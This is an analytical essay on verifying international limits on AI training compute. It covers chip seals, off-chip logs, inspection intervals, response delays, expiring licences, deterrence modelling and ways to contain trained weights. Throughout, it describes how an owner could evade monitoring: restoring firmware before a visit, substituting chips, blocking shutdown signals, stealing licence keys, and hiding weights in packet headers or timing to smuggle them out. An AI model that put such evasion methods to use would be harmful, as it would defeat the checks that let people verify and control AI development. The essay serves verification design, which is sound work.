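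Counters that only go up and fuses that can't be reset can record events inside the chip. Some devices already have rollback protection, which checks the version number of new firmware against a number in secure memory and refuses older versions. An antifuse is a tiny connection that doesn't conduct until a circuit applies a high voltage, which closes it permanently. Petrie and Aarne propose antifuses as a way to disable a chip after tampering, but a few of them could also keep a permanent count of how often the device was opened or its firmware changed. Inspectors would note the count at each visit and compare it with the events the owner had reported.

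These devices record only what the safeguard detects. If an attacker disables the sensors first, or attacks after their battery has run out, the count stays the same.

### Logs kept outside the chip

Records are safest when the owner doesn't control the only copy. In one version of Shavit's design, the chip sends each signed fingerprint of its weights to a server that inspectors trust. The chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt, so the owner can't delete the fingerprint later. A data centre with no outside connection would have to store fingerprints on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. This is weaker because the record then depends on the same firmware the owner might have changed.

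*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests another option, using devices vetted by both sides to record random samples of the data passing between chips or servers. Restoring a chip wouldn't change what a separate device had already recorded. To protect the owner's secrets, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes giving inspectors only signed fingerprints of the data and leaving the data with the owner. If inspectors later asked for some of the data, the fingerprints would show whether the owner had changed it. But fingerprints can't recover deleted data, so an agreement would have to treat missing data as a violation or at least as grounds for an investigation.

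The timing of the records matters as much as the timing of visits. Shavit's chips take records at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights into memory just beforehand. Shavit also considers letting a central server decide when to take each record, so that fewer are needed. But the owner might then have advance notice, if only of seconds or less, by detecting the server's signal and swapping the weights before the signal reached the chip.

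Shavit warns that an owner might also run firmware without logging and install the approved version shortly before an inspection. Inspectors would find the correct firmware and no sign of how long it had been there. Shavit proposes making each chip prove remotely, at an earlier date, that it is already running the approved version. One early proof doesn't cover the weeks that follow, so requiring further proofs at random times between inspections would be sensible.

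A tampered chip might stop sending records. Missing records from one chip are weak evidence of tampering, since at Shavit's rate of one record every ten days, an untampered chip has a 74% chance of recording nothing in three days. But the chance that 100 untampered chips would all record nothing in the same three days is e^(−30), less than one in a trillion. Missing records from that many chips would reveal even a three-day run, provided the owner can't blame a power cut or a broken network link. The IAEA handles this problem by having its equipment regularly report its own condition, so that staff can notice a failure or interference early enough to act.

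### Showing inspectors the wrong chips

An owner who can't restore the altered chips might show inspectors untouched ones instead, perhaps borrowed from another site. The main defence is to check each chip's identity. According to Shavit, manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically and electronically. A substitute would have the wrong number and, if the chips have registered keys, would also give the wrong signature.

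Inspectors also have to check the identities of the people they meet. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection where staff presented the replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone who meets the inspectors against a list the company submitted in advance.

To hide altered chips during a visit, an owner would also have to move them. Baker suggests posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and buildings to check anything leaving an area that their colleagues have not yet inspected. An owner might still claim that the chips selected for inspection had just left for another site. Baker therefore proposes a minimum holding period, so that every chip stays at each site long enough for inspectors to ask for it.

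Owners could also destroy evidence of tampering by reporting chips as broken and scrapping them immediately. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction of old chips, or that owners store them for a set period first. Inspectors could examine a sample during that period. They should also investigate any sudden rise in reported failures above the roughly 450 replacements a year expected in a fleet of 100,000 chips.

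For a longer record, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes random checks on the location and owner of chips from manufacture to destruction. According to the paper, existing chips would be a challenge because inspectors would have to reconstruct where those chips had been.

### Keeping watch between visits

Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of where material is and whether anyone has had access to it. They maintain it between visits with seals and cameras so that they don't have to remeasure everything each time. Baker reports that the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. Sealing every chip in the example would add 48,000 seals at a single company, but using one seal for each rack of 72 chips would add only about 670.

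Recent events in Iran show what happens when there is a gap in the record. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency told Iran in February 2026 that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Inspectors couldn't go in to find out what the vehicles were carrying. The agency has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so it can't say how many centrifuges Iran has. The US broadcaster PBS quotes the agency as saying that the "loss of continuity of knowledge" needs attention "with the utmost urgency".

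Cameras are only useful if the recordings survive. In June 2021, an apparent attack destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras at Karaj, an Iranian workshop for centrifuge parts. Iran then removed all four and showed them to the agency, but without the destroyed camera's data storage device. According to the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, the agency's head doubted that the footage was missing.

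A camera that continuously sends its pictures, or at least fingerprints of them, off-site would leave less room for such a dispute. The IAEA already transmits data off-site from some of its equipment, where the state agrees. It also uses two surveillance measures together where material is hard to measure again. If two cameras are each out of service 2% of the time and fail independently, both are out at once for about three and a half hours a year. Cameras that share a building, a power supply or a storage room do not fail independently, and at Karaj a single incident ended with all four cameras out of use.

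A gap in the record is a more serious problem for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA can usually resolve a doubt about a broken seal by measuring the material to check that none is missing. Chip inspectors can confirm after a gap that every chip is in place, but they can't tell from that whether the chips did forbidden training during the gap. Unless permanent records cover the gap, inspectors should assume forbidden training took place if there was enough time to alter the chips, complete the run and restore them. In the running example with a five-day restoration, that takes 95 days. For an owner who needs one day to alter the chips, three to train and one to restore them, it takes five.

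*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a rule that would fit this situation. If the authority can't get enough assurance about how chips are being used, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This prevents further training but doesn't show what happened during the gap.

Guards, cameras and sensors that watch the hardware continuously also defend against well-prepared attackers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that a state could rehearse on replicas in secret and use only methods that had proved reliable. The state would still have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt. Continuous monitoring makes this harder because restoring thousands of chips by hand takes many people and hours. Those people are also witnesses, and Baker counts interviews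 and tips from staff as a separate layer of defence.

### Permanent evidence or more visits

Planners with a limited budget can pay for safeguards that leave permanent evidence of tampering, or for inspections frequent enough to find chips while they are still altered. The cost of inspections depends mainly on the number of sites, while the cost of the safeguards depends on the number of chips.

Suppose a random, unannounced visit costs $25,000 and permanent evidence adds 1% to the price of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne guess that 1–2% is about the most that owners would ordinarily accept. Rahman's estimates imply roughly $50,000 of hardware for each H100, so 1% is $500 a chip, or $167 a year over a three-year life. Inspectors visit four times a year if the evidence is permanent; otherwise, they must visit often enough to have a 90% chance of arriving while the chips are altered.

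| Chips stay altered for | Visits needed a year | Extra cost of visits a year | Permanent evidence is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28 | $0.6 million | 3,600 chips |
| 10 days | 84 | $2 million | 12,000 chips |
| 4 days | 210 | $5.2 million | 31,000 chips |

On these assumptions, permanent evidence is a better purchase than visits for small sites, but not for large ones. At a site with 100,000 chips, better safeguards would cost about $17 million a year, which would pay for almost two visits a day. If the safeguards added 5% to the price instead of 1%, the fleet sizes in the last column would be a fifth as large.

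With permanent evidence and quarterly visits, inspectors will probably discover the violation eventually, but perhaps only after a short run is over. Frequent visits can catch a run in progress, because the chips have to stay altered during training. If inspectors give no effective warning, permanent marks add little to the chance of finding the tampering in time. They matter most when the owner has enough warning to restore the chips, or when the first visit comes after the run has ended.

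Some of the money should go on a few very thorough examinations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed four-level scale for auditing AI. The top level combines short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample hardware. The scale's designers say the highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Destructive testing alone is less demanding, and a laboratory that takes a chip apart may find traces of earlier work that an inspector in a data centre would miss.

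At a large site with a breakout window of a few days, inspectors need both permanent records and frequent visits. Resident inspectors could see technicians opening enclosures, but not a firmware change that an owner makes and reverses over the network. To detect such a change, they would depend on records that leave the site as the chips make them, and someone would have to read those records every day.

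## Allowing for the delay between a finding and a shutdown

Suppose someone reading a data centre's daily records notices that a hundred chips have stopped reporting. If those chips are training a forbidden model, the training continues while officials find out what happened, inform the governments involved, decide what to do and get the chips switched off. The running example assumes 10 days to confirm a finding (C) and 20 days for everything after that (the response lag, R). Arms control experience suggests that 10 days is realistic for C but 20 is optimistic for R, at least when the violator is a state.

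### Four steps before the chips stop

To confirm a finding, inspectors have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a failed network link or an unrecorded repair. They may need a second visit or a laboratory examination of the seal. They then report to the body that can order a response, which decides whether the owner broke the rules and what to do about it. Finally, someone with physical control of the site has to cut the power or remove the chips.

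Findings can be reported almost instantly. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give the US and Chinese governments everything the inspectorate receives, without filtering. If the violator is a company, its government can also act quickly by sending police to the site.

If the violator is a government, nobody inside the country can make it stop, so other governments have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or military force. The draft permits all three but treats sabotage and force as a last resort, after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless time is short. A training run of a few weeks would presumably be urgent enough to skip those earlier steps. Even so, a government would need great confidence in its evidence before attacking a foreign data centre.

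### Deadlines in arms control

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets deadlines for inspections that one member state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, much of it for negotiating the site's boundary. Inspectors can stay for 84 hours and must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. They have up to 20 days from the end of the inspection to produce a draft final report.

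Access is faster at most sites the host has already declared. The host must bring inspectors to the site boundary within 24 hours of their arrival and can then brief them for at most three hours. A registered data centre would resemble these sites, so 10 days is a reasonable estimate for confirming a finding there.

The 2015 Iran deal, which forms part of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, had slower procedures. If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared site, it first asked Iran for an explanation, with no fixed deadline. Once the agency requested access, the two sides had 14 days to reach an arrangement. A commission of the deal's members then had seven days to propose a solution, by consensus or by at least five of eight votes, and Iran had three days to carry it out.

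Restoring sanctions took longer. A government that accused Iran of a violation had to go through up to 35 days of talks before notifying the Security Council. Sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies couldn't protect it by blocking a decision.

| Procedure | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
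| Chemical weapons challenge inspection, up to the preliminary report | 12 hours' notice, 108 hours to get in, 84 hours on site, 72 hours to report | 11.5 days, plus travel |
| Iran deal: access to an undeclared site | 14 days of talks, 7 days for the commission, 3 days to comply | 24 days |
| Iran deal: return of UN sanctions | 15 days in the commission, 15 days with ministers or advisers, 5 more days in the commission, 30 days at the Security Council | 65 days |

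If a chip agreement took 24 days to settle access and 65 to respond, the longest workable inspection interval in the running example would be 30 + 60 − 24 − 65 = 1 day.

In practice, sanctions took far longer than 65 days to return. France, Germany and Britain began the dispute process on 14 January 2020, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The participants extended the talks nine days later, then indefinitely on 4 February. The three governments did not start the 30-day countdown until 28 August 2025, according to their joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. The sanctions returned that September, five years and eight months after the dispute process began. Iran still objected that the three governments had not completed the earlier steps, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism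 activation*.

Sanctions also don't physically stop the prohibited activity. The restored resolutions prohibit Iran from enriching uranium, but Iran responded by moving towards suspending an agreement with the inspectors, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The possibility of sanctions next month would give a data-centre owner little reason to stop a forbidden run that was a week from finishing.

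MIRI's draft agreement sets much shorter deadlines, which MIRI hopes will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before resorting to force. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. It must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the executive council calls for a challenge inspection.

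The council in MIRI's draft has to agree unanimously, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft's 24-hour limit is useful against smaller countries, but it doesn't limit the delay if one of the two largest AI powers cheats. The draft also sets no deadline for the council to rule on a violation.

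### Halting the chips before the case is proved

Inspectors could halt the chips on the first good evidence of tampering and confirm the finding afterward, while the chips are off.

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can pause a declared training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The director-general can also change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Following these models, an agreement could let inspectors order a shutdown on the day they find a suspicious seal. The order would lapse after 10 days unless they confirmed the tampering.

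In the running example, a shutdown within a day of the inspectors' visit would raise the longest workable interval from 60 days to 89. A shorter delay matters even more against a fast violator. With a one-day delay, a visit every two days would be just enough to stop an owner who tampers through the firmware in hours and then trains for three days.

Inspectors who act on early evidence will sometimes halt an innocent owner's chips. If hardware costs roughly $50,000 per H100 and lasts three years, leaving 48,000 chips idle for 10 days wastes about $22 million. Governments could agree in advance to compensate owners for mistakes, which should make inspectors less reluctant to act early.

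A shutdown order also needs someone who can enforce it. Resident inspectors could watch the power supply and confirm within minutes that the chips are off, but they couldn't overpower a state's guards. The agreement should treat an owner's refusal to shut down, like a refusal to allow an inspection visit, as a confirmed violation.

### Chips that stop by themselves

A tamper-responsive chip can reduce both C and R to almost nothing, because it disables itself without anyone having to confirm the finding or agree on a response. But a false alarm can destroy the chip.

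Petrie describes a milder response to tampering for the security blocks in his off-switch design. Attackers sometimes disturb a chip's voltage or fire a laser at it to make a circuit skip a security check. A detector inside each block could notice the disturbance and reset the block's usage allowance to zero. The chip would then stop until it received a new licence. A false alarm would briefly interrupt the chip instead of making it unusable, and a sudden rise in requests for new licences could alert inspectors to an attack in progress.

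### Licences that expire

Petrie calls the licence system a "deadman's switch" because the chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its licence. An ordinary off-switch needs a signal to work, and an owner could block that signal by shielding the chip or disconnecting it from the internet. If the owner of a chip with expiring licences does this, the chip can't receive a renewal and stops when its current licence expires.

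A security block renews its licence by generating a random number and sending it to the authoriser, the body that controls permission. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the block checks the signature before topping up its allowance. Each request uses a new random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

Expiring licences require agreement to keep chips running rather than to shut them down. If renewal requires signatures from both the United States and China, either can stop the chips by declining to sign, without having to persuade the other that a violation took place. The return of UN sanctions on Iran worked on the same principle. But each government could also shut down the other's data centres over an unrelated dispute, which could make such a system hard to negotiate.

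The length of the licence determines how much training the chips can do after the last renewal. The figures in the table are for 100,000 H100s at an assumed 40% utilisation.

| Licence lasts for | Training still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4×10^23 FLOP |
| 1 day | 3.5×10^24 FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4×10^25 FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0×10^26 FLOP |

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication after a network failure. A one-day licence would stop a run of 10^26 FLOP early on, but a run of 10^24 FLOP could finish in seven hours. Hourly licences would stop the smaller run too, but an hour-long outage would halt every chip at the site. Petrie also proposes some backup blocks with monthly licences, which on their own would leave time for a run of 10^26 FLOP. This shouldn't matter if the same chip also contains blocks with daily licences, since those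 would stop the run first.

The blocks count operations instead of hours, so an allowance worth seven days at full speed would last 17.5 days at 40% utilisation. Planners who want a firm limit on training should specify the allowance in operations.

All of this applies only to chips whose licence check still works. The authoriser stops a chip by withholding permission, which causes the chip's security blocks to halt it. Once an attacker has disabled most of those blocks, the chip can run without permission, so letting its licence expire has no effect. In the running example, the owner's untouched chips would stop, but the 48,000 tampered chips would carry on training, and R for the forbidden run would still be 20 days.

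Expiring licences are still useful in other cases. They disable stolen chips, as well as chips whose owner has falsified a usage meter but left the licence check intact. They also let a government that discovers tampering at one site shut down the same owner's untouched chips elsewhere, which puts the owner under financial pressure. Withholding licences might not prevent further tampering, though, since engineers may be able to work on a locked chip.

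An attacker who steals the authoriser's secret key can issue unlimited licences without opening any chips, so inspectors would find every seal intact. As countermeasures, Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. Planners who rely on licences should therefore treat key security as part of the inspection scheme.

### When the response is to resume research

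If nobody can shut down a violator, its rivals can at least stop restraining themselves. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this response for two countries that agree to stop improving their AI. One leads the other by six months. If the follower secretly resumes research, the leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up:

D + ℓ < T

D is the detection delay, ℓ is the implementation delay (the time the leader needs to restart) and T is the follower's catch-up time. The inequality resembles the timing condition for chips, but R ends when the forbidden training stops, whereas ℓ ends when the leader resumes work, which does not stop the follower's programme. The leader is also safe if the agreed pause ends before the follower can catch up.

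The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap. If the follower's own research advances at a steady speed a and the gap starts at G, then

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. If diffusion starts 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

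In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing capacity every six months. Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause has twice the research capacity of one that starts at the beginning. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. A scheme that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

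This is a reason to tighten inspection rules on a fixed timetable, or to limit new chips during the pause. Gan also suggests scheduling an earlier restart.

### What Gan's figures measure

The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The growth rate of compute and its effect on research speed are also assumptions. Gan chose the speed of diffusion and of the follower's own research to fit these inputs, so the decline to 5.7 months follows from assumptions rather than measurements. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, since a secret programme with more compute should catch up sooner.

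How quickly a follower catches up depends heavily on the leader's starting lead and on diffusion. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

Planners shouldn't use these catch-up times as the compute breakout window, B, because they describe a whole country's research programme, which would involve many experiments and training runs. A single run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so a violator could complete about nine such runs in a row in 8.6 months. If one such run could produce a dangerous model, a response that met Gan's condition could still come far too late.

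In the model, the leader can be overtaken and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. This happens if the leader waits out a planned 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the start and passes the level at which the leader stopped. Gan's condition therefore matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for military advantage.

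### Deterring a violation or preventing it

Gan's example assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating without a timely response and 1.0 if both end up racing. A cheat whom the other side catches in time gets 1.0. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating stops being worthwhile when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which gives p of at least 32%. That is enough to deter a government that calculates this way, but if it cheats anyway, it has a 68% chance of success.

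Gan assumes that findings arrive at random at a rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within T months is 1 − e^(−mT). With a 12-month window, deterring a cheat requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Limiting the cheat's chance of success to 10% requires ln(10) / 12 = 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Findings a month to deter | Findings a month to hold success to 10% |
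|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.40 |

Inspectors need more visits than findings, because a visit can miss the secret programme. If each visit has a 90% chance of uncovering it, achieving 0.19 findings a month requires a random visit about every 4.7 months. If the programme is well hidden and each visit has only a 10% chance, inspectors have to visit about every 16 days.

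In the example, neither country would pay for that much monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs each 27 × m, so the most they would accept is 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate, a country that cheated would have about an even chance of success in a 12-month window. The example shows that two governments could rationally sign an agreement that deters cheating but would probably fail to stop it if it happened. Because the cost figure is invented, the example doesn't show that prevention is unaffordable in reality.

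Deterrence also depends heavily on the payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to nations. If undetected cheating were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the required chance of detection would rise from 32% to 62.5%. A government that expects advanced AI to give it lasting military dominance might value undetected cheating even more. Companies may be easier to deter, because their managers can go to prison. If a single successful violation by a state could be catastrophic, planners should use the prevention figure.

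A slow response makes even deterrence harder. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9 of the pause if there is no implementation delay, until month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay. Each month of delay therefore shortens cooperation by about four months. The model treats every finding as true and public, so any time governments spend arguing over evidence would shorten it further.

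The threat to restart has to be believable as well. With the payoffs above, the leader gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it restarts. Gan also models a scenario in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Then the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race. No amount of monitoring would deter the follower until about six months into the pause, when safety research had made a race less dangerous. Governments that fear a race that much need a response that stops the violator's chips.

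## What to do about weights that have already been trained

When an authority stops a forbidden training run, the owner still has the weights trained so far. Weights are harder to recover than stolen plutonium, because nobody can be sure they have found every copy of a file.

### How easily weights spread

A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8×10^12 bits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives about the same size for the leading open models. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could copy the whole model out of a data centre in about 13 minutes, and an ordinary 100-megabit connection could do it in 22 hours. The model would also fit on a portable drive.

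Inspectors can't detect copying by checking whether the weights are missing, because the original stays in place. Shavit accepts that someone could copy the weights from a forbidden training run without being detected. Training itself also creates many copies. Barnett points out that developers usually keep several instances of the weights on different chips and save numerous checkpoints (copies from which training can resume).

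Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. MIRI's draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so an unmonitored cluster could run a model of that size. Shavit notes that chips exchange much less data when running a model than when training one, so consumer graphics cards can be used instead of specialised accelerators.

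### What an interrupted run is worth

A training run that proceeds at a steady pace has done half its computing halfway through its scheduled time. If inspectors stop it then, the owner still has the last checkpoint, which is a working model with about half the planned training.

That model is worth much more than half as much as the finished one. Shavit cites research suggesting that a model's loss (its prediction error) falls at best logarithmically as compute increases, so each doubling brings the same improvement as the last, or a smaller one. Ho and colleagues' capability formula has the same shape. If 16 months of progress at the frontier is worth about 80 times as much compute, as their estimates imply, halving the compute sets a model back by

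16 × ln(2) / ln(80) = 2.5 months

The table applies this to a run of 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows how long the owner would need to finish the run on 1,000 hidden H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Share of the run completed | How far behind the finished model | Time to finish on 1,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 7.1 years |
| 25% | 5 months | 5.9 years |
| 50% | 2.5 months | 4 years |
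| 75% | 1 month | 2 years |
| 90% | 12 days | 9.5 months |

The hidden chips would need almost eight years to train a model to the threshold from scratch, but only two if the owner kept a checkpoint from a run that was three-quarters complete. If a run is interrupted at that point, inspectors should assume that the owner is only 2.5×10^25 FLOP away from the threshold. To resume training, the owner would also want the running averages that training software keeps for each weight, which can make a checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone. Even a checkpoint ten times the size of the weights would take only about two hours to copy over a 10-gigabit link.

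These figures are rough. Across the range of Ho and colleagues' estimates, losing half the compute sets a developer back about two to three months. Their formula also describes completed runs, and a model from an interrupted run is usually somewhat worse than one from a shorter run that finished as planned. This is because developers normally improve the result by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training. But an owner who expects an interruption can plan for it, or do a brief version of the final stage later on fewer chips.

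### Whether a twofold violation matters

Shavit's argument that a violation of less than twofold may have limited consequences rests on the same logarithmic relationship.

Data on released models give this some support. Epoch AI lists the open model Kimi K2.5 at 5.8×10^24 FLOP, with a score of 148 on its capability index. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute and scored 150, while Grok 4 used about 86 times as much and scored 147. Developers' methods seem to differ so much that a factor of two in compute would be hard to notice. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after the other two, and Epoch AI labels their compute figures speculative.

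A small average improvement could also include one dangerous new ability that nobody predicted. And small violations can add up. If inspectors ignored any overrun of less than twofold and counted each round of further training separately, an owner could nearly double the model's total training several times. An agreement should therefore count all the training in a model's history.

If doubling the training compute beyond the threshold makes a model hardly more dangerous, then a model with half the threshold compute is nearly as dangerous as one at the threshold. Planners can tolerate a twofold overrun only if they set the threshold well below the amount of training they consider dangerous. That margin would also make stopping a run halfway a success, because the owner would be left with a model that is probably still safe.

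### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have required companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app. The FTC alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

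A recent case shows how much deletion can depend on a company's word. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. In April, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai said it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and that Clarifai itself certified the deletion to the agency.

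A deletion order can stop a company from openly selling a model, since customers and competitors would notice if the sales continued. It does much less to stop an owner from keeping a secret copy. The FTC may also be losing interest in these orders. Law360 quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures".

A government that had destroyed every copy of a model's weights might have no way to convince its rivals, which is why Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". A tamper-proof log of the training wouldn't be enough, because attackers can sometimes recover weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, and a developer with its own chips would find this much easier than an outsider would.

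### Proving that a machine's memory is empty

Inspectors can get evidence that a particular machine no longer holds the weights. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector sends the machine a random starting number, and the machine must use the number to calculate enough values to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows just enough time to look them up. If the machine had kept the weights, it would have no room for some of the values and couldn't recalculate them before the deadline.

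samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes the engineering firm Amodo's tests of this method on Nvidia H200s. The engineers assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the server's processor could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation. They designed the values so that recalculating a missing one would take at least 65,536. From the tests, they estimate that wiping a GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes without its disks. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. A test drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only 160 over a full terabyte.

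The owner has to wipe all connected machines at once, since otherwise the weights could move from one to another. Each machine has to leave some memory unwiped for its operating system and drivers, which samdorey expects to get below about one gigabyte. If every eight-chip server in a fleet of 48,000 chips kept one gigabyte, the total would be about six terabytes. That is enough to hide several copies of a one-terabyte model, unless inspectors can check what the unwiped memory contains. Network switches have memory too, and the engineers haven't yet worked out how to wipe it. Even a perfect wipe of the data centre wouldn't erase copies that someone had already taken out on a drive.

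Regular wipes may be more useful for preventing training than for removing weights that have already been trained. Suppose a data centre has permission only to run approved models. If its trays had no disks, the operator could wipe each one daily and reload the approved weights, which would take 43 minutes a day, or 3% of the tray's time. A secret training run would lose its progress every day unless the owner could copy that progress elsewhere first.

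### Keeping the weights inside the building

An authority can recover a model only if it can reach every copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests confining weights to a few physical locations during training and use. Other parties would need a way to verify that these locations are secure, even against insiders. The paper warns that security strong enough to resist the most capable states could take many years to develop, so work on it would need to start long before anyone trains a dangerous model.

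Limiting outgoing data is one part of dealing with weights that have already been trained. The table shows how long it would take to transfer out a one-terabyte model at different rates.

| Rate at which the owner can send out weights | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3 years |

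A low limit is impractical for a site that serves many customers. Cankaya and colleagues note that chatbot services often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. A site sending a million tokens a second would need 200 megabytes a second for the packaging alone, enough to move the weights off the site in under an hour and a half. Inspectors would therefore need to check the content of the data as well as the amount.

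Cankaya and colleagues propose fingerprinting the traffic at a gateway, so that inspectors can later choose some of it and have a secure facility repeat the computations that supposedly produced it. Hidden weights would show up as output that the declared model could not have generated. An owner could also hide information in arbitrary numbers in a packet's header or in the delays between packets, so the gateway would replace those numbers with random ones that both sides help to generate and remove the timing patterns. If the owner could still hide one byte per token at a million tokens a second, smuggling out a terabyte would take about 12 days.

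The gateway at the site's boundary stops an owner from removing the results of a secret training run only if guards keep out hidden connections, and it doesn't directly stop the run itself. The owner might also not need to remove the weights, because the model could run where it is and its most valuable output might be small. A plan for a cyberattack or a more efficient training method could fit in a megabyte.

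Where these controls work, they give the authority more time. If E is the time needed to smuggle out the finished weights, the authority can still secure them if

D + R < F + B + E

R now has to include seizing every storage device at the site. Without controls, E is 13 minutes, which is too short to matter, but a limit of one megabyte a second raises it to 12 days. The owner could send out earlier checkpoints during the run, so E protects only the last part of the training. The extra time helps against a company whose own government can send police, but a state that controls the building can disconnect the gateway once it no longer minds being caught.

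### Limiting the chips that run the model

Once weights have escaped, governments can still try to limit how many copies run. Barnett suggests they could either look for forbidden uses, such as biological weapons development, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover every cluster large enough to run the dangerous model, including very small ones, which Barnett warns may be prohibitively difficult.

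Small hidden sites are the main weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find only sites with more than about 10,000 H100s. If each copy of a model needs 16 H100s, a site just below that size could run about 600 copies. That might be too few to replace a large company's research staff, but a single copy might be enough to help someone plan a biological attack. Controlling chips therefore offers more protection against uses that need many copies.

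The same chips can also do more work each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Those small models are newly trained, so the finding doesn't show that a stolen large model will soon fit on one card, but an owner who has the large model could use its answers to train a smaller one.

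### How long an illicit model stays ahead

If other developers keep working, an illicit model should lose its advantage fairly quickly. The best available evidence is the lag between models with downloadable weights and the leading closed models, which has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

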